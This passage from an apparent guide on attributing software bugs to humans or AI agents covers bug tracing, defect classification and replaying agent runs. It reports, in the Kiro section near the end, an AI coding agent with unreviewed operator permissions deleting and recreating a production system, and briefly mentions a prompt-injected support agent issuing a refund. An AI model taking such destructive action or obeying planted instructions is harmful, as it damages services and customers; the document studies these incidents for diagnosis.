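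For the corrected set, the researchers changed four of the wrong reference answers and left out the other three along with the nine ambiguous cases, leaving 67 cases. Claude Code's F1 on this set was 0.938. This fairly measures how well it finds an introducing commit when there is one clear answer, but a team tracing its own bugs can't leave out the unclear cases. The corrections may also favour Claude Code somewhat, since its disagreements with the reference answers determined which ones the researchers checked for errors.

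### When a later change triggers an old bug

In the four cases about when a bug begins, an earlier commit had added code with a latent bug, one that did no harm at the time. The bug appeared when a later commit changed how the program used that code. Kondo and colleagues confirmed this with tests. With the same input, the program worked before the later commit, failed after it and worked again after the fix.

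A similar bug could occur at the shop. Suppose the coding agent writes a function that subtracts coupons from a price and doesn't stop at zero. The checkout accepts only one coupon per order, and no coupon is worth more than the cheapest item, so the total is never negative. Months later, a developer lets customers combine coupons, and a $15 order with two $10 coupons comes to −$5.

Researchers' rules give three different answers to who introduced this bug:

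| Rule | Who introduced the bug |
|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues tell their agent that a commit which merely triggers an existing bug does not count | The coding agent |
| Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues look for the first version that fails the test | The developer |
| Higo and colleagues require every commit that was necessary for the failure | Both |

An investigator could reasonably name either commit as the source of the bug. The agent's function lacked a limit from the start, and anyone repairing the bug would probably add one there. But the shop worked correctly until the developer removed the condition that had kept the function safe. The but-for test doesn't settle the choice, because the bug would not have occurred if either commit had been missing.

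A reasonable rule is to assign the bug based on what the earlier code was supposed to do when it was written. If the request required the function to handle any combination of coupons, the agent introduced the bug. If the request was based on one coupon per order, the developer did. In either case, the record should include the other commit as a contributing cause. A team should choose its rule before counting bugs, because if agents write most of the new functions and people mostly connect them, changing the rule would reassign a whole group of bugs from agents to people or the reverse.

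### What changes when agents write the code

Large rewrites are a problem for any method that traces bugs through line history. When an agent rewrites a module or translates it into another language, every line in the result is new, and `git blame` stops at the rewrite. SZZ would then attribute an older bug to the agent if the bug was carried over into the new code. An investigator can check for this by running the failing case on the last version before the rewrite. If it fails there too, the bug predates the rewrite, and the search should continue in the old code.

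Refactoring causes the same error on a smaller scale. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues cite a study from before coding agents in which 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flagged as introducing bugs were refactoring changes. That share would grow if agents refactor code more often than people did. These mistakes would bias a comparison of human and AI work, because they count against whoever did the refactoring. R-SZZ could make the bias worse by always choosing the latest candidate. L-SZZ always chooses the largest, so it would be biased against agents if their commits tend to be larger.

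Squashing commits also limits every tracing method. If a developer squashes an agent's draft together with their own corrections, the trace ends at the combined commit, and only the original branch or a line-level record can separate the agent's changes from the developer's.

After finding the commit that introduced a bug, the investigator still has to establish whether a human or an AI wrote the faulty lines. Errors at the two steps accumulate. If tracing finds the right commit for 80% of bugs, the authorship label is right for 90% of commits, and these errors are independent, both are right for only 72% of bugs. Some of the wrongly traced bugs will still be attributed to the correct origin by chance.

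It is also uncertain how well the published accuracy figures apply to AI-written code. Rosa and colleagues collected their fixes from commits made between March 2011 and January 2021, before coding agents were in use, and Kondo and colleagues drew their 79 cases from that collection. Agents' changes may be easier to find because their commit messages are longer, but large rewrites would make the search harder. A team should measure accuracy on some of its own bugs.

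### A procedure for tracing a bug

The following steps combine the tools with checks by a person:

1. **State the correct behaviour.** Write down what the code should have done and when that requirement took effect.
2. **Isolate the fix.** Mark the lines that repair this bug and ignore the rest of the commit. If the bug came back and someone fixed it again, use the last fix.
3. **Write a test** that fails just before the fix and passes after it.
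4. **Collect candidates in two ways.** Run `git blame` with `-M` and `-C` on the marked lines, or on the surrounding lines if the fix only adds code. Separately, have an agent search the whole repository and give evidence for its answer. Remove anything from the fix's message that names a suspect.
5. **Read each candidate.** If it only moved, reformatted, merged or restored code, continue from the version before it.
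6. **Run the test** on the candidate and on the version before it. A pass followed by a failure shows where the failure began. If both versions fail, look further back.
7. **Look for other causes.** Check whether a requirement or an outside service had changed, and whether the failure also needed an earlier or later commit.
8. **Identify the contributor** from records made during the work. If there are none, enter the author as unknown.

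The test for the rounding bug is an order of three $4.96 items, which should come to $13.39. The test fails both before and after the clean-up, so the clean-up agent did not introduce the bug. It also fails on the coding agent's commit, but it can't run on the version before that because the shop had no discount feature yet. The accounting rule was already in force, so the coding agent's commit introduced the bug. The manager's omission of the rule can be seen only in the request, not in the code.

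The sixth step is often the hardest, because old versions may no longer build or may depend on services that have changed. In that case, the investigator has to reason from the code, as Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues did, and should record that no test confirmed the result.

Nobody can do all this for thousands of bugs, but a team can run an agent on every bug and have people check some of the answers. Claude Code cost about $0.17 per run in Kondo and colleagues' study, so three runs on each of 1,000 bugs would cost around $500. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. When all three runs gave the same answer, it matched the original reference in 57 of 68 cases. In the 11 cases where the runs disagreed, only 9 of the 33 runs matched it (calculated here from the published totals). People should check every bug on which the runs disagree, along with a random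 sample of the rest, because 11 of the 68 unanimous answers also did not match the reference.

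## Classifying an error by type and phase of origin

To learn which part of its work keeps producing bugs, a team has to describe many bugs in the same terms. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues developed the best-known scheme for this at IBM and set it out in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992). "Orthogonal" means that the categories do not overlap, so each defect should fit only one type.

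### What people record

Orthogonal defect classification (ODC) records some facts when someone reports a defect and others when someone repairs it. According to the software site AgileConnection, the opening fields are the activity under way (such as a design review or a test), the trigger (the kind of review or test that exposed the defect) and the impact on the customer. For a defect found after release, the person who supplies the fix fills these in. That person also completes the closing fields, which are the defect's type, a qualifier (whether something was missing or incorrect) and the source (the place in the code that needed correction). IBM's *正交缺陷分类方法、应用和流程*, a slide deck in Chinese, adds two closing fields, age (whether the faulty part was new or old) and target (the kind of work product that needed fixing).

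The programmer chooses the type based on what the repair changed. The 1992 scheme has eight types, shown here with invented examples from the online shop.

| Type | What the repair changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, which needs a formal design change | The shop cannot refund part of an order |
| Interface | How one component calls another | The checkout passes a discount of 10 where the code expects 0.10 |
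| Checking | Validation of data before use | The checkout accepts an order for −2 items |
| Assignment | A few lines, such as a starting value | The discount is set to 1% instead of 10% |
| Algorithm | A procedure, without a design change | The rounding bug |
| Timing/serialization | The handling of shared or real-time resources | Two customers buy the last item at the same moment |
| Build/package/merge | Version control or packaging | A release leaves out a finished repair |
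| Documentation | Manuals or maintenance notes | The help page gives the wrong refund period |

Chillarege and colleagues chose not to ask programmers which phase a defect came from, because they regarded the answers as opinions, which vary in accuracy and don't carry over to an organisation that divides its work differently. A programmer who has just changed three lines knows what those lines did, but may be guessing about a design meeting months earlier. This objection is weaker if the team has kept the request and the agent's session, because a second person can then check the answer.

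### How types point to a phase

People can discover a defect long after its phase of origin. In one case from *Learning from Past Mistakes*, a user's search failed with an error message because someone had installed the database server without its text-search component. The code was correct, so the defect's phase of origin was installation.

ODC uses a defect's type to infer the phase in which it originated. A function defect points to high-level design whether a unit test or a system test finds it, and a timing defect points to low-level design. A team can therefore compare the mix of types found at each stage with the mix it expects. For example, function defects should be common in early reviews and rare by system testing, when the whole product runs together.

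Chillarege and colleagues applied this method to an IBM component. In the last period of development, which roughly matched system testing, the number of defects almost doubled, and function defects made up nearly half of them. They concluded that the component needed another design review more than further testing. They had chosen it knowing that its development had gone badly, so the example illustrates the signal but doesn't show how reliable it is.

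The order of the counts also matters. If reviewers find many function defects at design inspection, and testers then find few in the function test but many in the system test, the design is still weak and the function test probably missed defects it should have caught.

Triggers help a team choose its checks. IBM's records of a class of memory errors in the MVS operating system showed that boundary conditions were the leading trigger and that timing triggered only 12.4% of the errors. People at IBM had believed that timing was the main trigger, which would have justified testing on many hardware configurations. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of the errors than that testing, for the same money or less.

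A team that adopts coding agents can't keep using the mix of defect types it expected from human programmers. If 20 of 100 defects are function defects and agents eliminate 40 simple assignment defects, function defects rise from 20% to 33% of the total even though the design is no worse. The team should look at defect counts per unit of work as well as shares, and work out a new expected mix.

A bigger limitation is that omitted requirements will be missing from the statistics whenever the repair is small. The repair for the rounding bug, for example, rewrites two lines of a calculation, so the bug's type is algorithm, which points to detailed design or coding and not to the manager's request.

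### The extra fields for AI work

To keep the request in view, a team can add a separate record for each origin of a defect. It should give the phase, the contributor at that phase, the instruction supplied, the model and tools, and whether the specification settled the matter. The standard fields for the rounding bug come first:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Live use |
| Trigger | The accountant compared the takings with the accounts |
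| Impact | Takings a few cents short |
| Type and qualifier | Algorithm, incorrect |
| Source | The `discountedTotal` function |

The bug then gets two origin records because it is both a requirements defect made by a person and a coding defect made by an agent.

| Field | First origin | Second origin |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Requirements | Coding |
| Contributor | The manager | The coding agent |
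| What went wrong | Left out the rounding rule | Chose a rule and did not flag the choice |
| Instruction supplied | Not applicable | "Take 10% off each order" |
| Model and tools | None | `vendor/model-20260901`, which opened `AGENTS.md` and `src/cart.ts` |
| Did the specification settle the matter? | No, the request did not mention rounding | No, nothing the agent opened stated the rule |

The last field is the most useful for separating human from AI origins. If the request had stated the right rule and the agent had ignored it, only the coding record would remain. If the request had wrongly asked for rounding item by item, the agent would have followed it, and only the manager's record would remain.

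"Specification" should cover anything the contributor could read, including comments in the code. Zietsman (2026) learned this by accident while testing whether AI reviewers could find planted bugs that broke a convention of a specialised field. In the first run of one experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with its description. After Zietsman replaced these descriptions with neutral ones, Claude missed an incorrect interest-rate interpolation method in all five attempts.

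In a further experiment, four AI reviewers each made five attempts to find a broken rule about hospital diagnosis codes, and none succeeded. Claude also defended a planted error about aircraft fuel reserves as the official rule every time. These were a handful of bugs chosen to be obscure, so the results are weak evidence of how often reviewers fail. But they suggest that an AI system shouldn't fill in the specification field unless it has the organisation's own rules. At the shop, someone who knows the accounts should fill it in.

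### Defects with two origins

*Learning from Past Mistakes* shows how phase of origin is used as a routine field in defect records. The study covers 374 resolved defects, drawn at random from eligible records for six systems at a large software company. Its scheme has 18 origin categories. For 253 defects, the engineer who fixed the defect had picked the origin from a list. The other 121 predated the list, so an AI model inferred their origins from the engineers' notes on the cause and the fix, and people reviewed its answers.

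The study's author judged all 121 inferred origins correct. In a stricter test, a senior manager who had not helped develop the scheme classified 55 of the 374 defects without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with 80% of the origins (95% confidence interval 68% to 88%). This sample could include engineers' labels as well as the AI's, so the 80% doesn't measure the AI's own accuracy. But people who can see a proposed label may well accept it too readily, so a team should do at least some of its checking without seeing the labels.

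Fifteen defects, or 4%, had two origins, which brought the total number of origins to 389. In one, the payroll system miscalculated pay because of a faulty database procedure and a separate data change that duplicated an input. In another, a document would not save because the client software sent a wrong parameter and the server relied on an unsuitable identifier. A safeguard against only one of the two errors might not have prevented the failure.

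Coding accounted for about 68% of the origins and design for only 26. If the company had recorded only one origin per defect, the totals would have omitted 15 origins. In the extreme case that all 15 were design errors, the design count would have fallen from 26 to 11, and the company would have had much less reason to review its designs earlier.

The scheme has no category for errors made by an AI system, although the company had used Claude for coding since April 2025. If Claude wrote a faulty line, the form could only record it as a human coding error. Two-origin defects are probably more common than 4% where agents write much of the code, because one arises whenever an agent completes a vague request with a wrong guess.

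### Kinds of error in AI-written code

*AI-Generated Code Issues* has the most detailed list of problems in AI-written code, with 87 types. Besides using the 20 interviews, the researchers searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for the problem they were fixing. They read all 914 matches, of which 230 were genuine, 485 were false matches, 131 were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates. Some messages were ambiguous, such as "fix bugs by Cursor", which could mean that Cursor had written the bugs or found them. The researchers also read 299 shared conversations with ChatGPT and found 453 exchanges with a visible coding mistake.

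Functional correctness problems were the largest group, at 38.8% of the genuine cases. The mix of problems depended heavily on the source. Wrong algorithms appeared 54 times in conversations but only 7 times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. A team that classifies only committed bugs will therefore underestimate how often its agents choose a bad approach and how much work people do to catch these mistakes.

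Some of the errors are characteristic of language models. There were 69 calls to functions or attributes that do not exist. In one commit, Copilot updated the OpenSSL library to a new version and made up the checksum that the script uses to verify the download. In one conversation, ChatGPT extended a program and dropped methods it had correctly added earlier.

All of these fit the existing ODC types. The imaginary functions are interface defects, the checksum is an assignment defect, and the dropped methods are missing-function defects. But a made-up checksum and one a person mistyped would get the same label, even though they call for different prevention. Adding a field for how the error arose is better than creating new types for AI, because keeping the existing types allows comparison with human work.

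The researchers identified a clear reason for 186 issues. They attributed 116 to the model, most often because it had lost track of a long conversation, invented an interface or ignored instructions. They attributed the other 70 to the prompt, including 43 to incomplete requirements and 24 to ambiguity. These figures exclude issues without a clear reason, so they don't show the overall split between people and models. The researchers also assigned each issue to either the model or the prompt, which doesn't allow for shared causes. For example, the rounding bug would count as an incomplete requirement, and the agent's failure to ask would go unrecorded.

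Comparing AI work with human work requires the same tasks and the same categories for both. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public repositories and had three AI models write a version of each from its short description. In each language, they ran the same static analyzers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, on the human and AI versions. One researcher assigned 834 analyzer rules to six ODC types, two others reviewed the assignments, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

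The AI functions had about half the lines and half the branching of the human ones. Human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-changed projects, while AI code had more simple, repetitive faults such as unused parameters. Part of this difference may arise because the human functions had a history inside a project and the models wrote theirs in isolation. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5 for Python and Java. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks they had selected for being prone to problems. The analyzers found defects in about two thirds of them, but because of that selection this is not a general defect rate.

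The ODC labels in this comparison don't identify a phase of origin. Chillarege and colleagues reserved the function type for errors that need a formal design change, but Improta and colleagues' nearest category includes unused parameters, which a programmer can simply delete. The number of rules also limits what the analyzers can find, since only one Python rule covers timing, compared with 19 for C. The analyzers probably wouldn't flag the rounding bug, because rounding each item is good code in a shop with different accounts.

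### Rejected pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) used the AIDev dataset to test whether rejected pull requests, which GitHub already records, can serve as a list of agent errors. They kept pull requests by five coding agents in projects with at least 500 stars, removed those without human comments, and read a sample of 353 rejected ones.

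Only 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or nobody pursuing them. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no usable evidence, so the share of agent failures could be anywhere from 35.7% to 68.8%, depending on how many of those 117 were agent failures.

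The mix also varied by agent. Clear failures made up 47.8% of the rejected pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 24.2% of those from Devin. But 45.1% of Devin's rejections came from workflow, and a project's habits affect that figure as much as the agent does, so Devin's lower share of clear failures doesn't show that it writes better code.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts such rejections very differently. It puts only 13 of 600 (2%) in its "agentic" category, which covers problems such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions, and puts the 99 cases of failed builds or tests under "pull request". Counting those 99 as agentic would raise the agents' share to about 19%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the many pull requests in that sample that no one reviewed.

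Some agent pull requests are rejected because a tool failed, not because of the code or anyone's decision about it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 23 cases in which the agent's provider had failed, for example because Copilot had reached a request limit. A classification form therefore needs a value for tool failure. It also needs "unknown", which people should expect to use often, because 64.1% of the rejected agent pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) had closed without any explanation.

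### Agreement between raters

A classification is only useful for counting if different people would give the same defect the same label. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters in the blind check in *Learning from Past Mistakes* agreed 80% of the time, which gave a κ of 0.76 because chance alone would rarely produce agreement among 18 categories. The same 80% would be much less impressive with only two labels, "human" and "AI". If both raters chose "AI" for 80% of defects, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and κ would be only 0.38.

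Agreement also falls as the labels become more detailed. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, two researchers first labeled each item independently, and those who both found an issue agreed as follows:

| Source | Same broad category | At least one identical detailed label | Exactly the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 65% | 44% | 40% |
| Conversations | 76% | 47% | 42% |
| Interviews | 81% | 57% | 40% |

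The researchers were still developing the categories as they worked, so a team with a finished list should do better. But small differences between detailed types are not very reliable unless a second person has checked the labels.

Raters can agree closely even when the categories don't suit the question, because the definition they apply may differ from the one a reader has in mind. Peralta and colleagues reached a κ of about 0.90, yet moving failed tests to another category would have changed their result substantially.

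In mixed human-AI work, disagreements between raters do the most harm when they are about whether an error began in the requirements or the coding. If a person writes the request and an agent writes the code, raters who disagree about the phase also disagree about whether the error came from the human or the AI. In the industrial study, raters mostly disagreed about neighbouring categories, such as server code and database code, which does little harm when people wrote both.

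If raters must choose a single label, this uncertainty becomes a bias. Suppose a team has 100 bugs: 30 come from a person alone, 45 from an agent alone and 25 from both. If the rule is to attribute each bug to whoever wrote the faulty line, and agents wrote the code in all 25 shared cases, the totals are 70 for agents and 30 for people. If the rule is to choose the earliest phase, and those 25 began with a vague request from a person, the totals for the same bugs are 45 for agents and 55 for people.

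The team should report all three groups and decide separately how the shared bugs count in a rate. It should also have two people classify a sample independently, and publish how often they disagreed about the type and about the contributor. If they disagreed mainly about whether a request had settled the matter, the team needs a clearer rule for that field before it compares people with agents.

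## Investigating one failure across people, models and tools

If two raters disagree about whether a vague request or a wrong guess caused an error, an investigator can sometimes settle it by repeating the work with one thing changed. This takes too long to do for every bug in a tally, but is worth the effort for a failure that cost a lot of money, stopped a service or misled a court.

### The procedure

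1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone repairs the damage, copy the session transcripts, the files and databases as they stood, and the permissions that each tool had. Write down the exact version of every model, and ask the vendor how long it will stay available.
2. Build a timeline. For each action, note who or what took it and what they could see at the time. Mark any entry that rests on someone's memory.
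3. Find the first departure from what was required. Start at the request and move forward, comparing each output with the requirements in force at that moment.
4. Replay the work from just before that departure, with only that step replaced.
5. Find out why each later check missed the error. Ask what the checker had to look for, what they had in front of them and how much time they had.

Tracing the steps forward from the request helps an investigator avoid blaming the step where the damage became visible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The money leaves when the agent issues the refund, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

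The first departure and the step whose correction would have prevented the failure can be different, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records them separately. In the double rounding, for example, the developer's code departed from the accounting rule first, but correcting only that code leaves the total wrong.

### Replaying the work with one step replaced

For the rounding bug, the investigator can repeat the agent's session with and without the rounding rule in the request. Suppose the agent gets the rounding wrong in 16 of 20 runs with the original request (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%) and in 1 of 20 with the rule added (5%, with an interval of 1% to 24%). Tian and Pearl's lower limit then gives a probability of at least (0.80 − 0.05)/0.80, or 94%, that the missing rule was a but-for cause of the original error. That limit falls to about 60% at the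 least favourable ends of both intervals, so an important case may need more runs.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to score how well AI models diagnose failures. In its simulated back office for an online retailer, small AI agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. When an agent fails a task, the model being scored reads the whole run, picks one step and supplies one replacement action. The software restores the situation just before that step and lets the original agent continue from the new action five times, then does the same with the agent's own action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

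Without the second set of runs, many useless corrections would look effective. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time.

In one of their cases, an agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five without the change. Even the clearest results have wide margins of error. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and one success in five with a rate as high as 62% (95% intervals, calculated here).

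A repair can succeed even when the investigator hasn't found the origin of the error. In the same case, two models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none of five without the lookup. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective correction, even if it isn't made at the earliest cause. An investigator should therefore replay several candidate steps.

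At every step, Shah's method has the agent decide again and continue from there, many times. But a new decision at an early step also leads to new decisions at all the later ones, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, after which the run is bound to fail.

If two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah divides the effect between them with Shapley values. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution across all the combinations of other steps that the analyst could hold fixed. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these values add up to the total effect. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples. In one with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91.

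### Why a replay can differ from the original run

AI models can give different answers to identical input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word. Shah attributes this to how vendors' servers group requests, which changes the rounding in the calculations. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah got exact replays from a model run locally with a fixed random seed. For any other model, the investigator should report how often the replay reproduces the original actions.

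The software around the model can also behave differently when a run is restored from a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this without a model, using a fixed script in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

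The task's final result was the same in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference. An investigator should first replay the run without changes and compare it with the original step by step.

Often the records are too incomplete to replay a run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, had to rerun tasks with checkpoints because published logs contained only the agents' messages, which are not enough to resume a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that replay could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs (74%).

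The investigator also has to restore the files and databases that the agent changed. If the agent deleted an order and the investigator corrects only the transcript, the agent will continue from a situation that could never have occurred. The replay should use copies of the shop's systems so that it doesn't send customers real refunds.

If the vendor has retired the model, the investigator can give the same request to a newer one. This shows whether the newer model would make the same error, which helps prevent a repeat, but it is only indirect evidence about the old model. If several other models also round item by item, the request was probably too vague for most agents. Even if they all ask about rounding, the old model may have needed the rule in writing. The investigator can also correct the retired model's output by hand and rerun the later steps. This shows whether the faulty line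 led to the failure, but not why the model wrote it.

People can't repeat their part of the work either, because they now know what went wrong. The closest substitute is to give the same material to colleagues who haven't heard about the failure.

### Having AI find the decisive step

Reading a long agent transcript is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Its definition of a decisive error is close to the but-for test. An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

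Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step 14.2% of the time at best, when it read one step at a time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy for the step was close to zero.

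Newer methods do much better on some tests. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare the steps of a failed run by their words and word fragments, then pick the most suspicious one.

| Test set | How the failures arose | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Researchers inserted one error into a successful run | 90.9% |
| CatchBench (runs from Who&When) | Agents failed by themselves | 37.5% |
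| TraceElephant | Agents failed by themselves | 27.1% |

The labels in Who&When Pro are unusually reliable because, according to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators kept an inserted error only if it turned a success into a failure. But inserted errors may be easy to recognise by their form. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of them after the researchers masked the content words. On agent frameworks it wasn't trained on, the program found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% found by a rule that always names the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the same rule scores 88% on one set of airline tasks and 96% on one set of retail tasks.

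Uncertain labels partly explain the low scores on natural failures. Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive error. In seven of the 14, the labelled step contained no clear error. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but 7% of the uncertain ones.

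AI judges disagree even more. In *Executable Prefix Values*, three judges from different model families chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. The study also tested 10 steps that a human annotator had marked, and the agent's chance of success did not fall at 5 of them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information and keeps the different answers, which seems sensible for failures with several causes.

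DoVer, a system built by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan and guesses which step went wrong in each part. To test each guess, it rewrites the plan or instruction at that step and resumes the run from a checkpoint three times. The guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. These edits rescued 18% of attempts on the harder research tasks, 28% on easier ones and 49% on maths problems.

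On one set of 99 attempts, DoVer confirmed 16% of its guesses, refuted 21%, left 58% undecided and found partial support for the rest. The agents often could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no command for that. The main results also lack a control in which the agents resume without an edit, so some of the rescued runs may have succeeded by luck.

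Luck matters even more if one success is enough to blame a step. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. That rule works if everything after the replacement is deterministic. But if an agent would succeed in 20% of re-runs with no replacement, five attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time, even if the replacements had no effect.

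The best of the 13 models in ReplayRCA, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed by a statistically significant amount, and five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Current models are therefore good at suggesting steps to test, but an investigator should ask more than once and confirm the answer by replay.

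### The wrong citation in Concord Music v. Anthropic

In May 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic against a group of music publishers had to explain to a federal court how a false citation had got into sworn testimony. The testimony was a written declaration about sampling by Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows that a footnote in the declaration cited "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. The link beside it led to a different article, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

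The publishers' lawyer raised the problem at a hearing on 13 May. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, one of Anthropic's lawyers looked at the footnote on the spot and suggested that the study was real but the authors' names were wrong. The judge ordered a written response. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, gives enough detail for a timeline in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025).

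| Step | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a supporting article | A Latham lawyer, using Google | The right article |
| Format the citation | Claude.ai, from a link that Dukanovic gave it | Right journal, year and link, but wrong title and authors |
| Check the citation | The Latham team | Corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the title and authors |
| Review the declaration | Chen and the lawyers | Read the article itself, but left the footnote as it was |

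The error first appeared at the formatting step, since the article and the link were both correct before then. Two other mistakes from the same step support this. It changed the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and added the word "Lower" to the company name Windward Environmental.

Dukanovic's declaration includes neither the request nor the version of Claude, so outsiders can't replay this step. The lawyers said they had preserved their records, so they may be able to. They could give the same model the link several times, then the text of the article's first page several times. If the citation was wrong only with the link, the model had probably not read the linked page, and pasting in the text would prevent the error.

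In the manual check, the checkers opened the link and read the article but missed the error because they were checking whether the article supported Chen's claim, which it did. Comparing every part of the citation with the article's first page would have caught the error. The checkers also edited the faulty citation when they corrected the numbers, so a log that lists text under its last editor could have shown a person as the source of the false title.

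The two sides described the error differently. Dukanovic called it "an honest citation mistake". Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) said that the testimony contained "hallucinations generated by Claude". Both descriptions are compatible with Dukanovic's account, in which Claude introduced the error and several people missed it. Latham's announced remedy included several more levels of review, which should catch more errors but doesn't stop the formatting step from producing them.

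### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was disrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. One of them said engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervention. The agent was Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes.

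Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

If the newspaper's account is right, the permissions and the agent's decision were both but-for causes. Kiro could not have deleted the system with narrower permissions, and the permissions would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a more cautious repair. Amazon's argument shows only that a person could have made the same mistake, and Gizmodo pointed out that a person did not make this one.

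It would be more useful to know how often an engineer with the same problem and permissions would have deleted the system. Amazon could estimate this by recreating the fault in a copy of the system and comparing what Kiro does over many runs with what engineers choose. According to TechRadar, AWS never published its internal report on the incident, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, a check that would apply whether a person or an AI system proposed the change.

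### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI on much weaker grounds. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the organisations' explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in a network fix |
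| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Systems that did not restart after security patches |

Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI or agents. It had begun deploying the faulty network fix in the summer, months before the outage. Failures that appear in the same week may have been introduced at different times, so their timing is weak evidence of a common cause. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked.

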